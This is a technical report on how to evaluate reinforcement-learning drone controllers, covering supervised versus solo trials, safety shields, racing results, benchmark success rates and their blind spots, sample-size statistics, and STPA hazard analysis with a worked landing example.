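The 38 successes in 180 missions were the best unaided result among six versions of the policy that Lee trained with DAgger. The second-round version reached 94.0% with the supervisor, compared with 82.6% for the first-round version, but it did worse alone. A developer who chose between them by supervised score would therefore have picked the weaker policy. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, since only the first-round policy succeeded in 29 of the same 180 missions and only the second-round policy succeeded in 14.

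The supervised missions took place in the training forests and the solo missions in new ones, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The expert also took over when the drone was about to fail, so the policy's 64% share of flying time overstates its contribution to the supervised missions. For example, if a mission contains ten dangerous moments and the policy has an 86% chance of handling each one, it will complete about 22% of missions. If a supervisor corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, the success rate rises to 87% without any improvement in the policy.

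An evaluation has to state who or what was flying the drone, what triggered each takeover, and whether the supervisor that took over will be on board in service. The supervisor in this trial could not be used in service because it needed the position of every tree.

Lee also tested a "shield" that could stay on board. It is a set of fixed rules that stores the obstacles the camera recently detected and alters or replaces the policy's commands, so it acts partly as a fallback controller. With the shield, the first-round policy completed 94 of the 180 missions (52.2%) instead of 38. Crashes fell from 130 to 40, while timeouts rose from 5 to 42.

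The 52.2% is a fair score for the policy and shield together, but the policy's contribution is unclear. With the shield, all six versions scored between 43% and 52%, and Lee has not yet tested the shield with a simple program that only heads for the next waypoint. The shield can also cause accidents. In 36 trial missions with its first version, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the shield was controlling the drone.

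### Racing close to the limits

Racing drones fly many times faster than the drones in these trials, and their developers try to use all the thrust the motors can produce. A drone that rounds a bend with a 10 m radius at 20 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 40 m/s², about four times gravity. It needs a thrust-to-weight ratio of at least 4.2 to do that without losing height, and at exactly 4.2 it has no spare thrust to correct an error.

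In 2023, a University of Zurich team's drone, Swift, beat champion human pilots. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) notes that this happened in a controlled laboratory setting. In October 2026, researchers from Delft University of Technology published a journal account of a win in an April 2025 race at an international competition in Abu Dhabi.

*MonoRace* (2026), the team's own description of the system, reports that the drones flew two laps of a 100 by 30 m indoor hall, through 11 square gates with 1.5 m openings, using only on-board sensors to work out their position. Image-processing software finds the gates and estimates the drone's position and motion, and a policy trained by RL turns that estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. According to a university press release quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI drone beats human champions for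 the first time*, this direct motor control lets the drone fly closer to its physical limits.

According to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, the drone finished the two laps in 16.56 seconds and reached about 102 km/h. It won the individual time trial, the knockout races against human pilots and a straight-line drag race. It came third in the race with four autonomous drones flying at once, which the team attributes to its inability to avoid other drones. But ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that at the next championship, in January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim narrowly won a best-of-nine final against an AI opponent.

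These results show that a learned policy can control a real drone at very high speed for about 15 seconds. They are weaker evidence of safety because times and placings do not measure how often a drone crashed. In the time trial, each team had 15 minutes and only its fastest time counted, so a policy that crashed on most attempts but completed one very fast run would beat a policy that finished every run slightly slower. To estimate a crash rate, an evaluator would need data from every attempt, including practice runs and runs that ended when the drone hit a gate.

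The rule also affects which policy a team should choose. Ferede and colleagues' highest-scoring racing policy crashed about 20 times as often in simulation as their cautious one. It might still be the right choice for a race, where a crash in an enclosed hall ends the run and perhaps destroys the drone. A crash over a street could injure someone, so a delivery company would have to give up much of the racing policy's speed.

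A race course is also unusually predictable. Live Science reports that the Delft drone flew without a preloaded map, but its developers knew that it would meet square gates of a known size, indoors, with no wind. The drone did not have to recognise a cable, choose between two gaps or turn back from a blocked passage. A policy that flies very close to the thrust limit on such a course may still be unable to navigate an ordinary garden safely.

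### Reported navigation hazards

Even when a drone sees an obstacle in time, a delay in responding to commands can make it avoid the obstacle too late. In Lee's simulator, the drone did not respond to a new velocity command for 0.24 seconds, then approached the commanded speed with a time constant of 0.5 seconds. A drone ordered to stop would therefore travel 0.74 seconds times its speed, which is 0.9 m at 1.2 m/s and 3.7 m at 5 m/s. The second distance is more than the 3.5 m spacing of the trunks in the densest test forests. In *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, a simple attitude controller lagged by about 200 milliseconds, or 0.8 m of flight at 4 m/s. The researchers removed most of the lag by giving the controller a target rotation rate as well as a target orientation.

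Sometimes the drone does not react because its camera points elsewhere. In 12 of the 25 collisions that Lee recorded in detail for the unaided first-round policy, the tree stood to the side, outside the camera's view. Across the tests, the learned policies chose a direction that the camera could not see, or where it had no valid depth reading, in 26% to 36% of their decisions. The expert did so in about 4% of its decisions on its own flights, so its recordings contained few examples of such choices. A monitor meant to brake the drone when the network's predictions became unreliable was inactive in the last second before all 27 recorded crashes (the 25 collisions and two impacts with the ground).

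Dead ends lead to timeouts more often than to collisions. The policy for large obstacles carries a summary of past images from one step to the next, but it keeps no map of where it has been. Its developers suggest improving its memory next. A real drone that cannot find its way out will eventually have to land wherever it is.

Thin obstacles can disappear from the camera image before it reaches the policy. Ou and colleagues found that a pole one pixel wide on the real sensor vanished when they simulated the camera directly at the policy's lower resolution, so they simulated the full sensor first and then reduced the image. Without that step, an evaluation would not test whether the policy can avoid such poles. Lee expects depth cameras to have trouble with branches and cables outdoors, and in strong sunlight. This prediction is untested because the simulated forests contained only upright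 trunks.

Drift in the drone's estimate of its own position is another hazard, though it was more anticipated than observed in these trials. Ou and colleagues' drone fixes its goal at take-off and tracks its own movement from there, so an error of half a metre shifts the apparent direction of a goal 5 m away by about 6 degrees. This hardly matters in open space. It matters more for Lee's shield, which keeps obstacles in memory for 15 seconds. If the position estimate drifts in that time, the drone may steer around an empty spot and hit the actual tree. Racing teams face the same problem at higher speed, and *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) is largely about correcting it. The Delft drone is about 30 cm wide, and a sideways error of 60 cm is enough to make it hit the frame of a gate.

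The policy for large obstacles tends to issue oscillating commands at the start of a flight, swinging the drone's heading from side to side, even though training penalised fast rotation. None of the 20 outdoor flights ended in a collision, so the swings did no visible harm at those speeds. They would matter more in a hard manoeuvre with all four motors near their maximum, when each swing reduces the thrust available to stay clear of the obstacle.

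## What a benchmark success rate shows and leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test flights that any developer can repeat. It specifies the scenes, how to choose starting points and goals, the limits on speed and time, and what counts as success. A controller flies many episodes, usually in simulation, and its score is the share that succeed, averaged over all the scenes. Controllers tested on the same benchmark can be compared, unlike those in the landing and navigation trials, where each team used its own course and definition of success. But a high average score is weak evidence that a controller will succeed on the rare flights that require nearly all of the aircraft's thrust.

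### FLYINGTRUST

Li and colleagues built the FLYINGTRUST benchmark to measure how the aircraft and the scene together affect navigation. All flights are simulated, using models of 18 existing quadrotors and 18 virtual ones, which are generally more agile.

Each aircraft flies in seven kinds of scene. Three are common in drone research: a forest, a town and a field of cylinders tilted at random angles. The other four are deliberately hard: narrow gaps, obstacles that force a sudden descent, mazes, and dense clutter generated from random noise. That gives 252 combinations of aircraft and scene, with ten flights in each. A flight succeeds if the drone reaches the goal within 90 seconds, flying at no more than 4 m/s, and stays within 2 m of it. A collision, a stop in the wrong place and a failure to find a route count equally as failures.

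Li and colleagues compared NavRL, a learned controller, with three optimization-based planners, which map the obstacles and then compute a smooth path around them. NavRL combines a policy trained by RL with a safety shield, and the researchers used its published network without retraining it. For reference, they also flew a program that heads straight for the goal without avoiding obstacles. The table gives success rates for NavRL, two of the planners and the straight-flight program, averaged across all the aircraft.

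| Scene | NavRL (learned) | Fast-Planner | EGO-Planner | Straight flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | Over 80% | Over 80% | Slightly lower | 10–20% |
| Tilted cylinders | Over 75% | Over 55% | About 35% | 0% |
| Sudden descent | Under 5% | 38% | 55% | 0% |
| Maze | Under 10% | About 15% | About 15% | 0% |
| Random clutter | Not tested | 15% | 28% | 0% |

The straight-flight results show that some successes in the forest required no avoidance at all.

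The benchmark then reduces each controller's results to one number:

score = 100 × Σ wₛwₘS / Σ wₛwₘ

final score = score × (1 − 0.3 × V / Vₘₐₓ)

Here S is the success rate for one scene and one aircraft, and wₛ and wₘ are the weights for that scene and aircraft. V is the variance of the controller's success rates across all combinations, and Vₘₐₓ is the largest variance of any controller in the comparison. The researchers gave the three common scenes a weight of 1.2 and the hard ones 1.0. They gave existing aircraft 1.5 and virtual ones 1.0.

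NavRL scored 37.8 before the variance penalty and Fast-Planner scored 37.3. NavRL's results varied most, so it lost the full 30% and finished at 26.4, behind Fast-Planner's 27.6. Li and colleagues give NavRL's score for reference only, because they could not run it in the random clutter. A buyer who sees only 26.4 cannot tell that NavRL usually succeeds in a forest but almost never when it has to descend suddenly. The score's weights also don't match any particular operation. A company that delivers to courtyards, for example, would need to give sudden descents far more weight.

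The results by aircraft are more relevant to the flight envelope. Fast-Planner and EGO-Planner succeeded more often on drones with a higher thrust-to-weight ratio and faster rotation, but did little better than flying straight on the weakest drones. NavRL's success rate hardly varied between aircraft and was the highest on the existing ones.

NavRL's steadiness may be due to its low speed, which never exceeded about 1 m/s although the limit was 4 m/s. A drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.4 needs about 5 cm to brake from 1 m/s and 83 cm to brake from 4 m/s, not counting the time it takes to tilt. At NavRL's speed, even the weakest aircraft had thrust to spare. The result is good evidence that a slow policy can work on many drones, but it does not show how the policy behaves when a drone runs short of thrust. A drone at 1 m/s can also cover at most 90 m before time runs out, so some of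 NavRL's failures in the mazes may have been timeouts rather than crashes. Li and colleagues also caution that results from one learned controller may not hold for others.

### Fair comparison and cheap screening

Benchmarks are still the best way to compare two controllers, because both can face the same obstacles from the same starting points. *FlightBench* (Yu, Yu et al., 2024) tested three learned controllers and three optimization-based planners in the same simulated scenes, with ten runs per test. In the hardest forest, the learned controllers succeeded in nine or ten runs. In the hardest maze, they succeeded in three to five, and the planners in two to six. A policy with full knowledge of the obstacles succeeded in nine maze runs, so the maze could be flown, and most of the failures came from the controllers' limited view or their decisions.

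A repeatable test can also isolate a cause. The software in FlightBench delays commands by about 45 milliseconds. One learned controller trained without any delay failed all ten runs of a hard course, but after training with random delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds it succeeded in five. The same change in training raised the policy with full knowledge of the obstacles from three successes to nine. Changes that large would seldom arise by chance, even with ten runs each.

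Yu and colleagues also measured the difficulty of each course by how narrow the free space was, how much the obstacles blocked the camera's view, and how sharply the route turned. For controllers that relied on a camera, blocked views were closely linked to failure. A developer can use these measurements to compare a planned route with the courses on which a controller failed, which isn't possible with only an average success rate.

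The researchers then flew two of the controllers on a real drone that received simulated camera images. As in simulation, both flew less smoothly on harder courses, and the learned controller flew less smoothly than the planner. This supports using the benchmark to rank controllers by smoothness. But the published comparison gives no crash rates for these flights, so it does not show that a simulated success rate matches a real one.

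Simulated crashes cost almost nothing. Li and colleagues present FLYINGTRUST as a way to decide which combinations of controller and aircraft deserve field trials, and say it does not replace those trials. For this purpose, a low score is more informative than a high one, because passing only meets a minimum requirement, while a controller that fails 95% of simulated descents needs more work before anyone flies it near people.

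### Averages dominated by easy flights

Suppose a policy fails in 60% of episodes near the edge of the flight envelope and in 0.5% of all others. If 2% of a benchmark's 10,000 episodes are near the edge, the policy fails in 120 of those 200 episodes and in 49 of the other 9,800. That is 169 failures in total, a success rate of 98.3%.

Now suppose the operator flies heavy parcels on gusty days, and 20% of flights are near the edge. Out of 10,000 flights, 1,200 of the 2,000 hard ones fail, and so do 40 of the 8,000 easier ones. The failure rate is now 12.4%, more than seven times the rate in the benchmark, although the policy has not changed. In general,

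failure rate = q × f(edge) + (1 − q) × f(elsewhere)

where q is the share of flights near the edge and each f is the failure rate in those conditions. A benchmark score combines all three quantities, so an operator with a different q cannot work out the failure rate from the score alone.

Developers who rely on the average can also choose the wrong improvement. Halving the failures in easy conditions would raise the benchmark score from 98.3% to 98.6%, and halving those near the edge would raise it to 98.9%, only 0.3 percentage points more. In the gusty operation, the first improvement would lower the failure rate from 12.4% to 12.2%, and the second would lower it to 6.4%.

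Real flights show the same concentration of failures, though less sharply. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, a drone tried to fly through a gap only slightly larger than itself. It succeeded in all 15 attempts when the gap was pitched at 30 degrees, 12 of 15 at 45 degrees and 11 of 15 at 60 degrees. The average success rate is 84%, but all seven failures came at the two steeper angles. Fifteen attempts per angle are too few to measure how quickly success declines, but a decline makes physical sense because a steeply tilted drone has little thrust left to hold its height.

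An average success rate can also stay almost constant while a policy gets much worse at some tasks. *RefineFly* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated drone that flies to an object described in words and succeeds if it stops within 20 m. The paper compared ordinary RL with a version that repeatedly practised tasks it had failed. With this extra practice, the average success rate over three test sets barely changed, from 49.17% to 49.07%. Success rose by 8 percentage points in familiar scenes and by 3 with unfamiliar objects, but fell by nearly 12 on unfamiliar maps.

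The results for individual tasks changed even more. Of 3,005 tasks, the second policy completed 526 that the first had failed and failed 503 that the first had completed. Anyone who replaced the first policy because the average was nearly unchanged would have introduced about 500 new failures.

The training data probably explain this. Eight of the 19 training scenes supplied only 4% of the examples, so most of the extra practice took place in common scenes. In a second stage of training, Wang and colleagues gave every scene an equal share and limited how far the policy could drift from its earlier behaviour. Success on unfamiliar maps rose from 31% with failure practice alone to 45%. These comparisons used a single random seed for evaluation, so the exact differences are uncertain.

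### Successes that were nearly crashes

Under a pass/fail rule, a drone that clears a wall by a centimetre scores the same as one that clears it by a metre. Measuring clearance, the distance from the drone's body to the nearest obstacle, shows the difference. *AirPlayground* (2026), an aerial navigation benchmark, calculates clearance by subtracting the drone's radius from the distance between the drone's centre and the obstacle's surface. A negative value means the drone has entered the space it was supposed to keep clear.

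Success and clearance can move in opposite directions. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) trained policies with a limit on how much they could violate a safety constraint over a whole flight. With a strict limit, one of the methods it compared succeeded in only 10.3% of flights.

With a looser limit, the same method succeeded in 97.7% of flights but had a collision rate of 92.75%, so a flight could evidently include a collision and still count as a success. The paper's proposed policy had a 100% success rate and a 0.44% collision rate, but its 5th-percentile clearance was 1.8 cm, meaning that 5% of cases had less clearance than that. In a harder test with twice as many obstacles, it still succeeded in 99.0% of cases, but the 5th percentile was an intrusion of 19 cm.

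Two controllers with the same success rate can also fly very differently. In FlightBench's hardest forest, the learned controller Agile and the conventional Fast-Planner each succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Agile flew somewhat faster, at 3.1 m/s compared with 2.5 m/s, but its score for jerk, which measures how abruptly acceleration changes, was more than 200 times as high. Abrupt manoeuvres use up thrust and rotation that the drone might need to correct for a gust. Evaluators could check for this directly by logging how often each motor reaches its maximum.

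One remedy is to define failure more strictly. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or if its total safety violations exceed a set budget. An evaluator could count every approach within 20 cm of an obstacle as a violation and set the budget at zero. Another remedy is to report types of failure separately. *ScanDreamer* (2026), which tests a navigation policy in 1,560 episodes, distinguishes collisions from timeouts. It also identifies collisions in which the drone was moving away from the direction its camera faced, which gives developers a specific fault to fix.

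### Tests that resemble training

A policy can score close to 100% on new scenes of the kind it trained on and still have serious weaknesses elsewhere. Azad, Huang and Li (2026), in *ClearNav*, provide an example. Their baseline used the training objective from *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*. To this they added penalties for flying fast near obstacles, pointing the camera away from the direction of travel, and moving sideways. The penalty for speed near obstacles, or proximity term, is

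|v| × exp(−2 × max(d − δ, 0))

where |v| is the drone's speed, d is its clearance and δ is a safety margin. Outside the margin, the penalty falls to about a seventh with each extra metre of clearance. Close to an obstacle, the drone can reduce it only by slowing down or moving away.

The proximity term made no measurable difference on new scenes of the training type. The policy succeeded in about 99% of episodes and collided in about 1%, with or without the term. A developer who ran only this test might have discarded it. The scenes came from the first stage of training, which the paper describes as an empty walled arena, so the term had little to act on.

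Azad and colleagues tested both policies in 18 cluttered scenarios that neither had trained on, with 5 to 80 obstacles, and flew each policy 2,304 times. The full method raised success from 90.3% to 97.1% and cut collisions from 8.2% to 2.9%. It did better in 17 scenarios and equally well in the other. To check whether the policies' different training speeds explained the gain, they re-ran four of the scenarios with only the proximity term added and both policies commanded to fly at 2 to 4 m/s. The term alone raised success from 90.6% to 97.2% and cut collisions from 8.4% to 2.6%.

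The full method had a higher success rate, but it also collided more often when the obstacles stood in a tight cluster. Collisions there rose from 8.6% to 10.9%. Success still rose slightly, from 87.5% to 89.1%, because the drone timed out less often. The tests were also slightly more lenient than training, because they counted a collision at 25 cm from the drone's centre instead of 30 cm.

Moving obstacles, which were absent from both policies' training, lowered success rates much more. The full method succeeded in 73.9% of flights and the baseline in 64.0%, but with only 24 flights per scenario the difference could be due to chance. In a separate test with obstacles crossing at 5 m/s, the baseline succeeded in 37.5% of flights. The baseline's success rate was therefore about 99%, 90% or 38%, depending on how far the test differed from its training.

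If training and testing use the same narrow ranges of wind speed, payload and battery voltage, a near-perfect score is evidence only about performance within those ranges. Testers can test beyond them by increasing the wind speed or the delay in steps.

### Too few flights

Even a test that matches the real operation can miss a common failure if it is too short. Suppose each flight fails independently with probability p. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

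(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A drone that fails on 13.9% of its flights, or about one in seven, would still complete 20 in a row 5% of the time. The 20 collision-free outdoor flights in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* therefore cannot rule out a collision rate that high. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a success rate of at least 83.2% for the same record, which allows a failure rate of up to 16.8%. This limit is higher because the survey uses a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% at each end.

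FLYINGTRUST tests each combination of aircraft and scene with ten flights, so its success rate for any one combination is even less precise. According to the intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from 72% to 100%. The average for a scene is much more precise because it covers 360 flights, but an operator who owns one type of drone needs the result for that type.

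Comparing two imperfect controllers also takes many flights. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 trials of each controller. Continuous measurements such as clearance can reduce that number. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, cites a comparison that needed 80 pass/fail trials but only 18 with a continuous score. Continuous scores help a developer decide which controller is better on average, but a good average clearance does not show that crashes are rare.

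For low failure rates, the formula simplifies to p ≈ 3/n. Showing that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 flights therefore takes about 30,000 flights without a failure, or 750 hours at 90 seconds per flight. If one flight fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000 flights. A simulator can run that many, but the resulting limit applies to the simulated drone, and the sim-to-real gap remains.

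The flights must also be independent, so GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new random disturbances for every episode. Repeated flights through one forest mostly test that forest, so a claim about forests in general depends more on the number of forests than on the number of flights. ClearNav was tested on 128 flights per scenario, eight in each of 16 layouts, which gives less information about new layouts than one flight in each of 128 layouts would.

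Finally, the test flights must match the real operation. Suppose a policy completes 30,000 benchmark flights without a failure, but only 600 of them (2%) are near the edge of the flight envelope. Those 600 successes are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.5% in flights near the edge. In the gusty operation, where 20% of flights are near the edge, that would mean one failure in every 1,000 flights, ten times the maximum rate that the benchmark seemed to establish. About 6,000 of the 30,000 flights would have to be near the edge to support the 1-in-10,000 claim for that operation. The tester would first have to know which combinations of wind, payload and manoeuvre bring the drone near the edge.

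## Hazard analysis of a learned drone controller

Engineers can use hazard analysis to identify many dangerous combinations of command, weather and surroundings before the aircraft flies. Several teams have applied one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to drones. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA on the principle that inadequate control can cause an accident even when no part has broken.

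### How STPA works

An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then writes a constraint for each hazard. For example, the hazard "the drone is too close to an obstacle" becomes the constraint "the drone must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles".

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and machines give commands and what feedback they receive. In a delivery service, an operator sends a destination to the drone's flight software, and the software sends commands to the motors. Sensors send readings back to the software, which reports the drone's position to the operator. Each controller relies on a process model, its estimate of the state of whatever it controls. For example, the flight software estimates the drone's height, and this estimate can be wrong.

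The analyst then takes each command in turn and looks for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not give it when the situation requires it.
- The controller gives it in a situation where it causes a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues too long.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, recommends writing each entry in a fixed format that names the controller, command, context and hazard. In his example, a car's computer shifts into park while the car is moving. The context is essential because the same command is harmless in a stationary car.

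The fourth step is to find the loss scenarios behind each unsafe command. Thomas sorts them by where the fault occurs. The controller may make a wrong decision even though its feedback is correct, or the feedback may be wrong or missing. A correct command may arrive late, altered or not at all, or the aircraft may receive it correctly but respond wrongly. In the last step, the analyst writes safety requirements to prevent these scenarios.

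### Accidents without a broken part

Two older methods focus on component failures. An engineer builds a fault tree by starting from an accident and working back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. A failure-mode table lists each component and what would happen if it broke.

A fault tree can also produce a probability. Suppose a spacecraft has three touchdown sensors, and each fails once in 1,000 landings. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion landings. Thomas mentions a figure of this size as one that can make a design look safe.

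In Thomas's account, NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its sensors and computer worked as designed. The lander's legs vibrated when they unfolded during the descent, which caused the footpad sensors to send the computer a brief signal. The computer treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines, and the lander fell and hit the surface at about 80 km/h. The software had no requirement to keep the engines on until there was an active indication of landing. Thomas says the safety assessment missed this gap because it relied on fault trees and failure-mode tables.

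In STPA terms, the computer gave the command "disable thrusters" while the lander was in the air. The analyst identifies this unsafe command by asking when it would be dangerous, before knowing of any fault that could trigger it. However, the example has the benefit of hindsight, and Thomas helped write the STPA handbook. It shows that STPA can describe this accident well, but not that analysts would have found the flaw before launch.

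### Why a single network is hard to analyse

A conventional drone has separate programs for detecting obstacles, planning a path and controlling the motors. An analyst can examine what each program passes to the next and ask what would happen if it were wrong. A policy that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands has no such intermediate outputs to examine. It has no separate "avoid the obstacle" command, because the same outputs steer the drone around a tree and towards its goal. Senczyszyn and colleagues point out that checking every combination of situation and command instead would take far too much computation.

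Loss scenarios are even harder to identify for a neural network. An analyst following Thomas explains a bad decision by examining the controller's responsibilities, its process model, how it interprets new information and how it chooses a command. In a network, all of these are spread across numerical weights set by training.

Experiments can reveal parts of how a learned policy works. Angelis and colleagues estimated a deck's tilt from information inside their landing policy, and Lee found that a navigation policy mostly repeated its previous command. Each experiment answered one question that the researchers had thought to ask, but neither produced a set of rules they could check for gaps.

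### RL-STPA

Senczyszyn and colleagues designed RL-STPA for controllers of this kind. (The similarly named STPA-RL is a different method, which uses RL to search for loss scenarios.) People still choose the losses and hazards. The analyst divides the mission into phases, which take the place of the control structure, and looks for unsafe actions in each phase. The policy trains on the whole mission so that it can learn behaviour spanning several phases, but it is tested one phase at a time.

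The framework allows phases to be identified by following the mission's timeline, grouping situations in which the network's internal activity is similar, or asking experts. The researchers applied the first method to successful missions and found three phases: take-off and open flight, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Successful missions are likely to contain few aborted landings or recoveries from an upset, so this method can omit situations where a drone is closest to its limits. Testing each phase separately can also miss problems at the transitions. For example, if every landing test starts from a steady hover, the tests don't cover a drone that reaches the pad still carrying speed from avoiding a tree.

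The analyst finds loss scenarios by experiment. The policy flies one phase of flight repeatedly while the tester adds sensor noise, delay or wind, or changes the obstacles, and the analyst looks for conditions that accompany failures. The findings lead to limits on where the drone may operate and to changes in training, such as stronger wind or a new penalty. The developer then retrains the policy and repeats the analysis until the risk is acceptable for the mission.

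### The forest-delivery drone

The researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor, that had to deliver a parcel in a forest. It could fly at up to 15 m/s and had to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles and leave the parcel within 0.5 m of the target. They listed four losses: death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone, and a failed mission. The three hazards were violating the minimum separation from obstacles or other aircraft, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

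The table gives the four unsafe control actions for obstacle avoidance, the only phase for which the paper reports results.

| Form | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The policy does not avoid an obstacle that the drone is approaching | Too little separation |
| Given wrongly | The policy makes an avoidance manoeuvre when there is no obstacle | No recovery from an excessive manoeuvre |
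| Mistimed | The policy starts to avoid the obstacle too late | Too little separation |
| Wrong duration | The policy avoids the obstacle too weakly to keep a safe distance | Too little separation |

The last entry is in the row for duration but describes the strength of the manoeuvre. The table has no entry for a true duration error, such as ending the turn before the drone has passed the trunk. No entry leads to the second hazard either, although a policy that keeps avoiding obstacles for too long may never reach its destination. Both of the paper's system-level constraints concern separation, so neither would prevent the drone from attempting a manoeuvre it cannot recover from.

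Even so, the analysis exposed a problem that the success rate concealed. The researchers flew the policy past a single tree 20 times in still air and scored the separation by itself:

penalty = −5 × (d₀ − d) / d₀

Here d is the distance to the obstacle and d₀ is the minimum separation. With a minimum of 0.25 m, a drone 0.1 m from the trunk scores −3 and one that touches it scores −5. All 20 flights succeeded, but the drone violated the minimum separation. Any evaluator who measured clearance could have found this, but the hazard analysis gave the researchers a reason to measure clearance and a limit to compare it with.

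The explanations for failures are less certain. In a 9 m/s wind, where success fell to 55%, the researchers used the drone's path to explain the failures and mainly blamed avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. But a drone that drifts into a tree may have received too weak a command, or the right command when its motors had no thrust left to carry it out. Training with more wind could correct the first fault, but the second requires a lower speed, a lighter load or a more powerful aircraft. A tester cannot distinguish the two from the path alone, and would also need to record the policy's commands and the motor speeds.

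As a remedy, the researchers added training stages with increasing wind, each lasting 3 million steps, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They left the results to future work, so the paper does not show that the analysis made the policy safer.

### A worked example for landing

The paper names descent and landing as a phase but gives no results for it. The following table is an illustration of how an analyst could apply the same method to a drone delivering a parcel to a doorstep. It is not taken from any published analysis. The hazards are:

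- **A:** The drone or its spinning rotors are too close to a person or object.
- **B:** The drone is near the ground and moving too fast, or tilted too far, to touch down safely.
- **C:** The drone is airborne without enough thrust to control its flight.

| Command | Not given | Given wrongly | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | The drone hovers over a clear pad until its battery runs out (C) | The drone descends while a child is on the pad (A) | The drone starts down before it has stopped drifting sideways (B) | The drone keeps its full descent speed until it hits the ground (B) |
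| Abort | The drone continues down after a gust has tilted it too far (B) | The drone climbs into the porch roof (A) | The drone starts to climb when it is too low to stop its descent (B) | The drone stops climbing while it is still beside the door frame (A) |
| Cut motors | The rotors keep spinning while a customer reaches for the parcel (A) | The motors stop while the drone is in the air (C) | The motors stop when only one leg has touched the step (C) | The motors stay off after a false touchdown signal (C) |

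The danger of a late abort depends on the flight envelope. A level drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.5 can slow its descent at about half the acceleration of gravity, so it needs 0.41 m to stop descending from 2 m/s. If a parcel lowers the ratio to 1.2, the drone needs 1.02 m. If the loaded drone must also tilt by 20 degrees to resist a crosswind, it needs 1.6 m, before adding any motor delay. An abort at a height of 1 m is therefore safe for the empty drone but too late for the loaded one.

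This gives the tester specific flights to run: aborts from several heights, with and without the parcel, in still air and in a crosswind. It also leads to a requirement that the drone start any abort above a height calculated from its descent speed, load and tilt. Below that height, continuing to a controlled touchdown may be better.

Each entry needs its own loss scenarios. For motors that stop in the air, Thomas's classification gives the following examples, which are also illustrative.

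| Location of the fault | Loss scenario | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The sensors show that the drone is airborne, but the policy cuts the motors because its training never penalised doing so early | Separate software blocks the command until a contact sensor confirms touchdown |
| Feedback | Tall grass makes the height sensor read zero | The drone needs both a low height reading and a lasting contact signal |
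| Transmission | A command from a cancelled landing reaches the motors after the drone has begun to climb | Every command expires after a fraction of a second |
| Aircraft's response | The motors stop without a command because the battery cannot supply enough power | The drone keeps enough charge for one full-power abort |

Most of these requirements apply to equipment around the policy, so engineers can meet them without understanding the network. But a requirement that prevents one hazard can make another worse. If the contact signal must last half a second before the motors shut off, a bounce is less likely to trigger the shutoff, but the rotors spin half a second longer beside the customer.

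### Earlier drone analyses

An analyst of an ordinary drone might first examine the commands "ascend" and "descend", which a person usually gives in small consumer models. In 2017, Plioutsias, Karanikas and Chatzimihailidou analysed such a system in *Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements for Small Drone Operations* and identified 3 hazards, 9 commands, 20 unsafe control actions and 31 factors that could cause those actions. The unsafe actions include deactivating the drone in the air and leaving it deactivated there.

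The researchers derived 70 safety requirements from these and divided them among aviation authorities, manufacturers, users and the drone's automation. They then read the manuals of 19 popular drones. Each drone's automation met between 21% and 79% of the requirements that applied to it, and more expensive models tended to meet more. This is a practical use of hazard analysis, since a buyer can check a product without flying it. But a manual shows only which functions the manufacturer describes. The percentages also weight every requirement equally, and the researchers did not compare them with accident rates.

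Plioutsias and colleagues caution that a drone can meet every individual requirement and still be unsafe, because causes can combine. They recommend testing it against complete loss scenarios, which they left for later work.

In *Integrating Vision Systems and STPA for Robust Landing and Take-Off*, Banik, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied a tilt-rotor drone that lands on a printed marker. Its controllers are conventional, so the researchers could divide the autopilot into smaller and smaller parts, down to the program that recognises the marker. They examined two outputs, the estimated position of the pad and the motor commands, and found eight unsafe control actions.

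One hazard is that the system reports a pad position when the marker is out of sight. Tsui and Kim's tracking software did something similar when it kept producing a mask after the pad had left the picture. In both systems, the pad's position passes from one program to another, where an analyst can inspect it. A policy that maps camera images directly to motor commands lacks that inspection point.

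Banik and colleagues also list motors that keep running after landing as a hazard. In their scenario, the software estimates that the landed aircraft is below its intended height, so the controller continues to command the motors. They propose adding a second height sensor to address this. For the marker, they propose using several tags of different sizes and having the pilot check before the mission that nothing covers it. This check would not help if something covered the marker during the flight. They have not yet tested any of these remedies.

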